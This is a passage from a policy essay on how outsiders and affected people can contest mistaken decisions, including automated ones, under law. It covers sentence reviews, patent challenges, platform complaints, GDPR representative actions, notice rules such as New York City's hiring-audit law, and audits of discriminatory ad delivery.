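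Smuha also accepts that many of these harms are not unique to AI and that environmental law has its own failings. The proposed right to go to court would apply to authorities that break the rules, so it would not help someone who objects to a system that is harmful but lawful.

The EU has since adopted part of the idea. Smuha criticized the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act because neither citizens nor campaign groups could complain to the authorities that would enforce it. Article 85 of the final Act, passed in 2024, lets any person or organization complain if they have grounds to think someone has broken it. The authority has to take the complaint into account but doesn't have to give the complainant a ruling.

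### Four channels for outsiders

Elsewhere, outsiders can already challenge a decision made in someone else's favor, which goes further than a right to be taken into account. The table lists four channels for doing so.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Unduly lenient sentence scheme, England and Wales | Anyone may ask, but the government's law officers decide whether to go to court | The Court of Appeal can increase the sentence |
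| Patent challenges, United States | Almost anyone except the patent's owner | The patent office can cancel all or part of the patent |
| Complaints under Article 20 of the EU Digital Services Act | Whoever reported the content | The platform can reverse its decision to leave the content up |
| Appeals to Meta's Oversight Board | A user who reported the content and has been through Meta's own process | The board can order Meta to remove the post, and can recommend changes to policy |

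### Sentences that seem too lenient

The lenient sentence scheme dates from 1988. A single request is enough for the law officers, who are the Attorney General and the Solicitor General, to consider a case. They can send it to the Court of Appeal only if the sentence seems to fall outside the range reasonably open to the judge. The offender does not face a second trial, so the scheme avoids the main objections to prosecution appeals against acquittals. The Attorney General's Office's *Report and Business Plan 2024* stresses that victims have no right of appeal, and calls the scheme an exceptional power that the law officers exercise in the public interest.

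In 2023 the office received 1,200 requests, of which 841 concerned sentences within the scheme. It referred 139 to the court, which found 81 percent of them unduly lenient and increased 93, so about one eligible request in nine led to a heavier sentence. In 2024 the office received 1,223 requests, 831 of them eligible, and referred 146. The law officers had reviewed only 577 requests in 2019, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sentencing* (2025). By mid-November 2025 they had received 846 that year, according to a later answer on Parallel Parliament, and the court had increased the sentence in 59 percent of the 102 cases it had considered.

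As with other appeals, the success rate is weak evidence of how many original decisions were wrong, because the law officers look only at sentences that somebody brings to them.

Many victims do not know that they can ask for a sentence to be reviewed. *Unduly Lenient Sentence Scheme* (2026), a briefing for Parliament by the Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales, describes what happened to Tracey Hanson, whose son's murderer received a minimum of 26 years in 2019. No agency told her about the scheme. She learned of it on the 28th day after the sentence, the last day for a request, and applied at once. The Attorney General's Office rejected her application because it had arrived outside court hours. The police told another woman, whose former partner had tried to murder her, that she could not challenge his sentence because he had received life, but she could have challenged his minimum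 term of eight years.

Offenders, by contrast, have a lawyer who explains their right to appeal, and judges can accept late appeals. The briefing cites an appeal that arrived 167 days after the sentence because it had been stuck in a lawyer's outbox. The court heard it and rejected it on its merits. The commissioner was campaigning for reform and chose these cases to support it, so they show how the scheme can fail but not how often it does.

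The government has accepted much of the criticism. In April 2026 it announced that victims and bereaved families would have up to six months to apply where the interests of justice required it, and that the authorities would have a legal duty to notify them (*Victims and bereaved get more time to challenge lenient sentences*, 2026). The bill containing these changes became law on 29 April (Westminster Brief, *Victims and Courts Act 2026*, 2026). Other members of the public still have 28 days to apply.

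More time and better notice will not help victims whose cases fall outside the scheme. In one case in the commissioner's briefing, a man who had beaten his partner faced a charge that the scheme covered. She died before the trial, and he then pleaded guilty to a less serious charge that it did not cover. He was sentenced to three and a half years, and nobody could ask for a review. The favorable mistake, if there was one, may have been the choice of charge, which the law officers cannot refer to the court. The scheme also excludes sentences passed in magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crime. Crabbe (2026) reports in *Some victims ‘could lose right to challenge sentences they consider too lenient’* that ministers have ruled out extending the scheme to these courts, even as they consider giving them new powers to jail people.

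Public campaigns draw attention to some criminal sentences and not others. In 2026 a judge gave youth rehabilitation orders, which involve no custody, to two boys who had raped two girls. After widespread outrage and multiple requests for a review, the Attorney General sent the case to the Court of Appeal, noting "a huge amount of public interest" (Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General refers Fordingbridge Three cases to Court of Appeal*, 2026). The court replaced the orders with detention (South China Morning Post, *UK teen rapists get detention after outrage at lenient sentences*, 2026). It considered custody "unavoidable" because the crimes were so serious and the boys had repeated them (CNA, *Two teenage rapists given four-year detention after UK appeal*, 2026).

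The court's reasoning suggests that the public had found a real mistake. One request is enough, so further requests have no formal effect and may slow other cases down. On its request form, *Apply to have an unduly lenient sentence reviewed*, the Attorney General's Office names a case already under consideration and asks the public not to send more requests about it, though it still welcomes applications from the victim and close family. Publicity makes sure that somebody asks in time. When a case gets no press coverage, the scheme depends on the victim having heard of it.

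More complaints also take up more of judges' time. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Court of Appeal, Criminal Division annual report 2024/25* lists the rise in challenges to lenient sentences among the reasons for longer waits at the court, which also hears appeals from people who say they are innocent.

### Patents and the companies that challenge them

When the US patent office grants a patent for something that was obvious or already known, the owner has no reason to object, but competitors do. Since 2012, they have been able to challenge the patent through inter partes review by filing a petition that cites earlier patents or publications. If the office decides the petition is strong enough to hear, a panel of judges at its Patent Trial and Appeal Board holds a trial and can cancel the parts of the patent it finds invalid. The challenger only needs to show that the patent is more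 likely than not invalid, while a federal court would require clear and convincing evidence.

The law lets almost anyone challenge a patent, but most challengers are already in a dispute with its owner. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), a presentation by a group that favors patent owners, cites a patent office figure that more than 80 percent of reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the challenger also disputes the patent. The procedure works well for these challengers because they have money, know about the patent and have a great deal to lose. But if a small firm leaves a market for fear of a bad patent and no one sues, the patent may never come before the board.

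Patent owners complain that large companies use the procedure to wear them down. According to C4IP, 54 percent of petitions challenge a patent that other petitions also challenge, and a 2018 study found that 56 percent of Apple's petitions challenged claims that Apple had challenged before. An owner who wins against one challenger still has to pay to fight the next. A 2008 Senate report warned that a big manufacturer might keep a small owner in such proceedings until the owner ran out of money.

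The 54 percent figure is weaker evidence of harassment than it looks, because it combines petitions by different companies. An owner who sues ten companies over one patent gives each of them a reason to challenge it. The figure for Apple is stronger evidence, although even a repeated challenge can be correct.

A rival's interests can also differ from the public's. The rival and the patent owner may settle, and the patent office can then end the case without deciding it. The rival gets a license, the patent survives, and customers keep paying the higher price. A group that represents the public would have less reason to settle, but it may be unable to appeal to a court if it loses at the patent office. The nonprofit Consumer Watchdog challenged a stem cell patent under an older version of the procedure and lost at the patent office. In 2014 a federal court dismissed its appeal because the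 group had suffered no injury of its own.

Recent changes show how quickly an agency can narrow a channel like this. In October 2025 the office's director, John Squires, took over deciding which petitions to hear, and the office proposed rules that would limit petitions further. Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups* reported that filings fell sharply at the end of that year, after the office had begun to disfavor petitions. *Squires Waives Deadline for Director Review Requests of Institution Decisions* (McDermott, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Squires also waived the 14-day deadline for asking the director to review a decision to hear a challenge. Normally only the patent owner would want such a review.

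Squires has since given up some of this power. *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges* (Quinn, 2026) reports that from 16 November 2026 panels of judges again decide whether a petition is strong enough to hear. The proposed limits were still not final in mid-October, a year after the office published them. *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (McDermott, 2026) described one group's campaign at that time to get them adopted. A White House agency was reviewing them and had held dozens of meetings with supporters and opponents, according to Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*.

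The office may have been granting more bad patents even as petitions fell. Law360's *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls* describes a Senate hearing where questions arose about whether the office had sacrificed quality to work through its backlog of applications.

### Posts that a platform leaves online

A platform that leaves up an abusive post makes a mistake in favor of the person who wrote it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can report content they consider illegal, and the platform has to tell them what it decided. If it decides not to act, Article 20 gives them at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. The author of a post has the same right to complain if the platform removes it, so all but the smallest platforms have to accept complaints from either side. A person who loses can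 take the dispute to an independent body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

The right belongs to people who have reported something, so someone must first find the post. A person whose photograph circulates in a private group may never see it there, and the group's members may enjoy it and not report it. The Act also gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organizations that national authorities have approved. They can look for content that its victims have not found, but each concentrates on its own field.

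Organized groups can report a post in large numbers only because they dislike its author. The Act requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the processing of reports and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. This works better against one persistent person than against a thousand people who each complain once. The number of complaints is also poor evidence that a post breaks the rules, and a platform that relied on it would let the best-organized group control what others can publish.

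Users of Meta's platforms can also go to the Oversight Board, which has accepted appeals about content left online since 2021. It receives hundreds of thousands of appeals of all kinds each year and publishes decisions on a few dozen, so for most people it offers almost no chance of a remedy. In a case decided in 2024, a user reported an AI-generated nude image of an Indian public figure. Meta automatically closed the report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, then closed the user's appeal in the same way. Meta removed the image only after the user went to the board, so an outsider corrected a mistake that the woman in the picture might not have known about.

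The board can sometimes address diffuse harm as well. Another user objected to a misleadingly edited video of President Biden, although the video harmed that user no more than anyone else. In 2024 the board agreed that Meta's rules allowed the post to stay up, but it called the rules incoherent and recommended changes. Meta then began labeling a wider range of AI-generated content, so the user helped to change the policy despite losing the case. But the board had to choose that appeal from a very large number, and a complaint about one post does not address the ranking system that determines how many people see it. Douek's criticism of case-by-case correction applies to outsiders' complaints as much as to authors' appeals.

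### Complaints on behalf of many people

An association can solve the problem of small stakes by acting for everyone at once. In the patent example, a consumer group with a million members could raise the $400,000 by collecting 40 cents from each. It can also hire people to investigate systems that its members know nothing about.

Article 80 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a nonprofit body to complain or sue for them. Member states may also let such a body act without anyone's request, which deals with Smuha's egocentrism problem because the body can act even if the people concerned are content. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that national law could let a German consumer association sue Meta in this way without naming any user whose rights Meta had infringed. A separate EU law, the Representative Actions Directive, lets approved organizations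 seek an order to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any consumer lost money.

Such cases can stop an entire system. The Dutch government used a program called SyRI to combine personal data and flag people who might be committing benefit fraud, without telling them they had been flagged. A coalition of civil society organizations sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy. Individual appeals could hardly have achieved this, because the people affected had no decision to appeal.

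Some complaints do not require an unlawful act. In the UK, approved consumer bodies can make a "super-complaint" about any feature of a market that significantly harms consumers, and the competition authority must publish a response within 90 days. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice made one about companies charging loyal customers more than new ones. It estimated that this cost loyal customers about £4 billion a year in five markets. No customer had received a wrong decision, and most did not know what other customers were paying.

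Associations are selective too, because they have limited money and choose cases that matter to their members, attract donors or seem likely to win. Consumers and privacy campaigners have well-established organizations, but people who pay slightly too much tax because of an error in someone else's favor usually don't. A public body with a duty to look at all kinds of harm could take up some of the cases that associations leave out, though it may be reluctant to challenge another part of the same government.

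### When the harm appears only in the aggregate

Complaints on behalf of others do not work in cases like Cook County's property tax model, which undervalued homes in some parts of Chicago. When some homes are undervalued, a local government that needs a fixed amount of money makes up the difference by charging everyone a slightly higher rate.

Suppose a county has a million identical homes, each with a tax bill of $6,000, and its model undervalues 100,000 of them by 10 percent. The total value on the tax roll falls by 1 percent, so the county raises its rate by about 1 percent. Each of the 100,000 favored owners saves about $545, and each of the other 900,000 pays about $61 more.

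An owner who pays the extra $61 has a correct valuation and nothing to appeal. Giving that owner the right to challenge a neighbor's valuation would not help much. If the model's valuations of single homes typically miss by 15 percent in one direction or the other, a home valued 10 percent too low looks like an ordinary error. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many valuations with sale prices. In a sample of 400 sales, the random error in the average shrinks to

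$$\frac{15\%}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.75\%,$$

and an average shortfall of 10 percent is then unmistakable.

An association could pay for that analysis, but it would struggle to turn the result into a complaint under a law like the GDPR, which protects people from misuse of data about them. The errors are in the data on the 100,000 favored owners, not the 900,000 who pay too much, so the association would have to use the favored owners' rights to raise those owners' taxes. Even if it won, correcting any one valuation would save each of the other owners a small fraction of a cent. To help the owners who pay too much, the law would have to allow complaints based on a statistical pattern and let the complainant ask the county to fix the model.

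## Whether telling people about automated decisions would let them contest errors

The homeowner who pays $61 too much at least gets a tax bill, but many automated decisions harm people who never hear about them. Lawmakers generally respond by requiring notice, which means telling a person that an organization made a decision about them, and usually how and why.

Whether notice helps depends on what the person doesn't know. Some people don't know that a decision was made. Others know about the decision but not that software made or influenced it. Still others know both but don't know that the decision was wrong. An organization can tell people about its decisions and its use of software, but it can't tell them about an error it hasn't found.

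### Ads and posts that never appear

An employer who advertises a job on Facebook chooses which users are eligible to see the ad, and Facebook's software chooses which of them actually see it. Eligible users it passes over receive no refusal. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought job and housing ads, gave each the same target audience, and measured who saw them. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for taxi jobs.

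The skew arose partly because advertisers compete in an auction for each user's attention, and some groups cost more to reach. The same ad reached an audience more than 55 percent male on a very low budget and less than 45 percent male on a high one. Facebook also predicted who would find an ad relevant. To test this, Ali and colleagues added pictures that were over 98 percent transparent, so users saw only a blank white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden picture, which suggests software had classified the image before any user reacted to it. An employer could cause this skew without intending or knowing about it.

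These results come from the researchers' own ads, and some of the skew might reflect who was qualified for each job. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) addressed this by pairing jobs that needed similar qualifications but had different proportions of men and women, such as delivery driving for Domino's and Instacart. It found skewed delivery on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. By then Facebook had stopped letting advertisers exclude people from job ads by race or gender. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) explains that removing those options did not stop the platform's own software from discriminating.

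Social media companies also make posts harder to find without removing them. In 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, learned from other people that his X account no longer came up in searches. X had restricted it after he posted about a controversial EU proposal on child abuse material. An Amsterdam court ruled in 2024 that X should have given him a proper explanation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must give the author its reasons when it demotes a post for being illegal or breaking its rules.

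That duty doesn't cover ordinary ranking, in which software puts one post above another without finding fault with either. A notice about every such decision would be useless because the software ranks posts again each time someone opens the app.

### Rejections by software

A rejected job applicant knows about the rejection but may assume that a person made it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a lawsuit in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. One applicant's rejection would have looked like any other, but according to the EEOC, the applicant applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview.

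Consumer Reports also mentions a reporter who answered an AI interview app entirely in German and scored six out of nine for competence in English. Applicants who know that such an app scored their interview can ask whether it works, but if they believe a manager listened, they have more reason to blame their own answers.

### Injuries that look like bad luck

The best figures on people who do not know about a mistake come from medicine, where researchers can look for injuries that patients have not noticed. The Harvard Medical Practice Study randomly sampled about 30,000 New York State hospital records from 1984. Doctors read them, identified patients whom treatment had injured and judged whether negligence was the cause. The researchers then searched the state's malpractice claims for the same patients. Of 280 patients injured by negligence, eight had filed a claim. After adjusting for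 how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated that about 1.5 percent of such patients had filed one.

Most claims in the sample came from patients in whom the reviewers had found no negligent injury. Official totals would have given a very different impression. The researchers estimated that New York had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims that year. If each claim had come from a different negligently injured patient, about 13 percent of those patients would have claimed.

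The study doesn't show why the others stayed silent. Some may have known about the mistake and recovered, or failed to find a lawyer. But a patient who gets worse after a doctor misreads a scan may assume the illness alone is the cause. Telling that patient whether a doctor or software read the scan would add nothing useful. For the patient to learn of the mistake, the hospital would have to discover it and admit it.

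### What organizations have to disclose

Laws on notice differ in when a person learns something and in whether the outcome has to be bad.

| Rule | When people learn something | Only after a bad outcome? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | When an organization collects their data, or soon after | No | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | When they ask | No | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | When a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them | No | 2 December 2027 |
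| EU AI Act, Article 86 | When they ask for an explanation | Yes, in their own view | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| US credit laws | After a refusal or an offer on worse terms | Yes | Already in force |
| California's privacy rules | Before a business uses the software | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's adverse-outcome disclosures | After the decision | Yes | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |

The GDPR requires an organization to disclose when it makes significant decisions by automated means alone and to give meaningful information about the logic behind them. Article 22 restricts such decisions and, where it permits them, generally lets the person demand human review and contest the result. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It held that an explanation must describe the procedure and principles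 actually applied to the person's data, in terms the person can understand. These duties generally don't apply if a manager genuinely weighs the software's advice before deciding.

The AI Act will go further, because its duty to inform people also covers systems that only assist with a decision. The duty applies to listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it to December 2027. Software already on the market by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make the systems they use comply by August 2030.

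The postponement does not mention the right to an explanation under Article 86, so the right falls under the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the amended Act. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Anyone who relied on Article 86 before then would face the objection that no system is yet legally classified as high-risk.

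The Act's list of high-risk uses includes placing targeted job ads. A company could try to inform people with a line of text under each ad, but only those who saw the ad would read it.

American credit law concentrates on refusals. A lender who turns someone down must give the specific reasons or say how to get them. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the agency that supplied it, so the applicant can check the report for mistakes.

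California's rules cover software that fully or largely replaces human judgment in important decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education and health care. A business must tell people before using it on them and explain the logic and the outcome to those who ask. The rules exclude advertising, so they do not cover a job seeker who was never shown a job ad.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a law replacing the broader AI law the state passed in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), it requires disclosures about adverse outcomes, meaning decisions that materially reduce someone's access to an opportunity or service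 or give them materially worse terms. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the rules in time, though a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay it.

Rules that require disclosure only after a bad outcome exclude favorable mistakes by design. If a lender's software misreads an income and approves a loan that the applicant can't repay, nobody has to explain the approval. This is reasonable if the purpose is to help people defend themselves. The general notices in Europe and California reach people who benefit from a mistake, but those people have no reason to object. None of these rules requires the organization to tell a third party, such as a rejected applicant's landlord, that it made a decision about someone else.

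### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of hiring software. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish the results. The law does not forbid using a tool that the audit shows to be biased.

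For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched employers' websites as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding anything.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of a human. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of this, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said that the law did not apply to them. Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different duties. Outsiders who find no notice cannot tell whether the employer has violated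 the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The students also sent no applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer gave only to applicants.

The audits that employers published may not be typical. US regulators suspect discrimination when one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that threshold. But in a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fail this test, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

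The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and job seekers could not sue under it. The researchers knew of no complaints. Someone who receives no notice has no way of knowing that the employer should have sent one, so the law depended on reports of violations from the unaware people it was meant to help.

An audit published by the state comptroller in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). It found that the city had received two complaints in two years and that three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline had gone to the wrong place. The city had also done poorly at finding violations without complaints. Its department found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's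 *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Few applicants in New York seem to have received a notice, so New York's experience is weak evidence about whether notice helps those who get one. It is better evidence that employers who can decide whether the duty to give notice applies to them will mostly decide that it doesn't.

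### Suing over a secret decision

Some people suspect that an authority has made a decision about them but cannot prove it. Courts have had to decide whether such people may sue, most often in surveillance cases.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The plaintiffs regularly spoke to people abroad whom the agencies were likely to watch. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing, because a future injury must be "certainly impending". The majority said the injury they feared depended on five assumptions: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this law rather than another power, that a special court would approve, that the interception would succeed, and that the plaintiffs would be part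 of the conversations collected.

If each assumption had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would hold with probability

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

Out of 100 people in that position, about 33 would have had their conversations collected, but the Court would turn away all 100 under its test. The four dissenting judges thought a high probability of interception was enough.

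A serious argument for the American rule is that if anyone who suspected surveillance could make the government confirm or deny it, a real target could sue just to find out. The majority also said the law could still be challenged, because the government had to notify defendants before using evidence from the surveillance against them in court. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been giving this notice when the surveillance had led them to other evidence. The Justice Department changed its practice and sent the first such notice in October 2013.

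The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Russian law required mobile networks to install equipment that allowed the security service to intercept calls. Zakharov, who ran a publishing company, could not show that anyone had intercepted his. The court found that the law could affect him, as it could any mobile user, and that Russia gave people who suspected surveillance no effective remedy, partly because they rarely learned of an interception unless it led to a prosecution. He could therefore challenge the law without proof that his calls had been intercepted, and he won. If Russia had provided an effective remedy, he would have had to show that something about his own situation put him at risk of surveillance.

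Secrecy thus helped Zakharov but caused the American plaintiffs to lose. The European court, however, ruled on the law and never established whether anyone had listened to Zakharov's calls. Such a ruling can improve safeguards for everyone, but it does not uncover past errors.

American courts have applied similar reasoning to ads hidden from some people. In *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered apartment ads on Facebook that several companies had aimed at people aged 50 or younger. Opiotennione, who was 55 and had been looking for a home, never saw them. She knew about the practice by the time she sued, so she would have learned little more from being notified.

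The court dismissed her case for lack of standing. Many younger users had not seen the ads either, and Facebook's software might not have shown them to her whatever her age. She had not asked the companies for information that was freely available on their websites. The judges contrasted her with the plaintiff in *Vargas v. Facebook*, who had searched for housing on Facebook at the same time and with the same criteria as a friend of another race, but had not received the ads the friend saw.

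### Errors that show only by comparison

People often discover discrimination only by comparing results, as happened with the bias in Cook County's valuations. Vargas needed a friend's results as well as her own.

Suppose hiring software invites 40 percent of male applicants to an interview and 30 percent of equally qualified women. It rejects 70 of every 100 women, but would have rejected only 60 if it had treated them like the men. So about ten of the 70 lost an interview because of the bias, and none of the 70 can tell whether she is among them. Each could receive an accurate notice that software screened her application, with the main reasons for the result, and still see nothing wrong.

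Comparing results with friends would not help much. If $n$ women and $n$ men pool their results, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7+0.4\times0.6}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.45}{n}}.$$

If a hiring tool selects 40% of applicants from one group and 30% from another, applicants who compare 20 results from each group are unlikely to detect the bias. The standard error of the difference is 15 percentage points, more than the 10-point gap they are looking for. With 500 results from each group, it falls to 3 points, and the gap becomes hard to miss. Usually only the employer or the software vendor has that many results. An audit like New York's would catch this bias, since 30 divided by 40 is 0.75, below the four-fifths line. For errors of this kind, the audit is more useful than the notice to applicants.

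Outsiders can sometimes make the comparison themselves. The campaign group Global Witness tested how Facebook delivered job ads in Europe, and the Dutch human rights institute accepted its research as enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. In October 2025 the French rights watchdog also found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's system, a ruling that Meta rejected, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports. In Washington, D.C., a local court has allowed a civil rights group's case about ad delivery to proceed and called the allegations "archetypal" discrimination claims, according to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying under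 the radar*.

Meta already has to make such comparisons for American housing ads, under a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice. It compares each group's share of an ad's views, $D_g$, with the group's share of all ad views among the users eligible to see it, $E_g$, and calculates

$$\text{variance}=\tfrac12\sum_g |E_g-D_g|.$$

Meta must keep the gender variance at or below 0.1 for 91.7 percent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views. The variance is 0.1 if, for example, men and women each account for half of the eligible views but men get 40 percent of the ad's actual views. To meet the requirement, Meta adjusts what it bids on the advertiser's behalf to reach different users, and it has extended the system to job and credit ads. People who would otherwise have missed an ad do not need to complain, or even know that they would have missed it.

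Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by running the same ads with and without it. The system reduced variance, but advertisers paid more for each person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allows this. In the example above, suppose an ad gets 6,000 views from women and 4,000 from men. If Meta cuts the women's views to 4,000, the variance falls to zero, although no additional men see the ad. Meta could also lower the variance by showing the ad repeatedly to the same men. Imana and colleagues instead divided the advertising budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's method did and cost advertisers less.

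An outside reviewer checks whether Meta meets its targets, but works from totals that Meta supplies and does not run test ads. Imana and colleagues found the extra cost by buying ads as any customer could.

### Whether informed people bring better challenges

A good way to test whether telling people about a decision helps them contest errors would be to tell a randomly chosen half of those affected and count the justified challenges from each half. Such tests are rare, and the nearest evidence comes from outside automated decisions.

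Greiner and Matthews (2015) sent letters to randomly chosen people in Boston whom companies were suing over debts. The letters explained what to do and roughly doubled the share of defendants who took part in their cases. Bhargava and Manoli (2015) wrote to 35,050 American taxpayers who had not claimed a tax credit despite an earlier government notice. Simpler letters, and letters that displayed the amount at stake more prominently, led to substantially more claims. The Boston trial did not measure the strength of anyone's defense, and the tax experiment concerned unclaimed money, not decisions people thought were wrong.

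In medicine, telling people about errors has not always led to more claims. Studdert and colleagues predicted in 2007 that routine disclosure of injuries would increase litigation. Yet after the University of Michigan's hospitals began to admit mistakes and offer compensation, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The offers may have mattered more than the admissions, and claims were also falling elsewhere in the state. Because the hospitals offered to pay without a lawsuit, the drop in claims does not necessarily mean that fewer injured patients were compensated.

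A justified challenge can also fail to help the person who brings it. Agron Hasbajrami pleaded guilty to a terrorism offense in the United States before the government told him that some of its evidence came from warrantless surveillance. The notice let him contest that evidence. More than a decade after his arrest, a federal judge ruled that searches of the collected communications had violated the Constitution, but let the evidence stand because the government's agents had acted in good faith.

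The clearest sign that people can find real errors comes from credit reports. In a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 randomly selected consumers reviewed their reports with expert help. About one in four disputed something that might affect their credit score, and one in five got at least one report changed. For about one in 20, the correction raised their score enough to move them into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these people would have found the errors anyway. The expert help also went well beyond what a notice provides.
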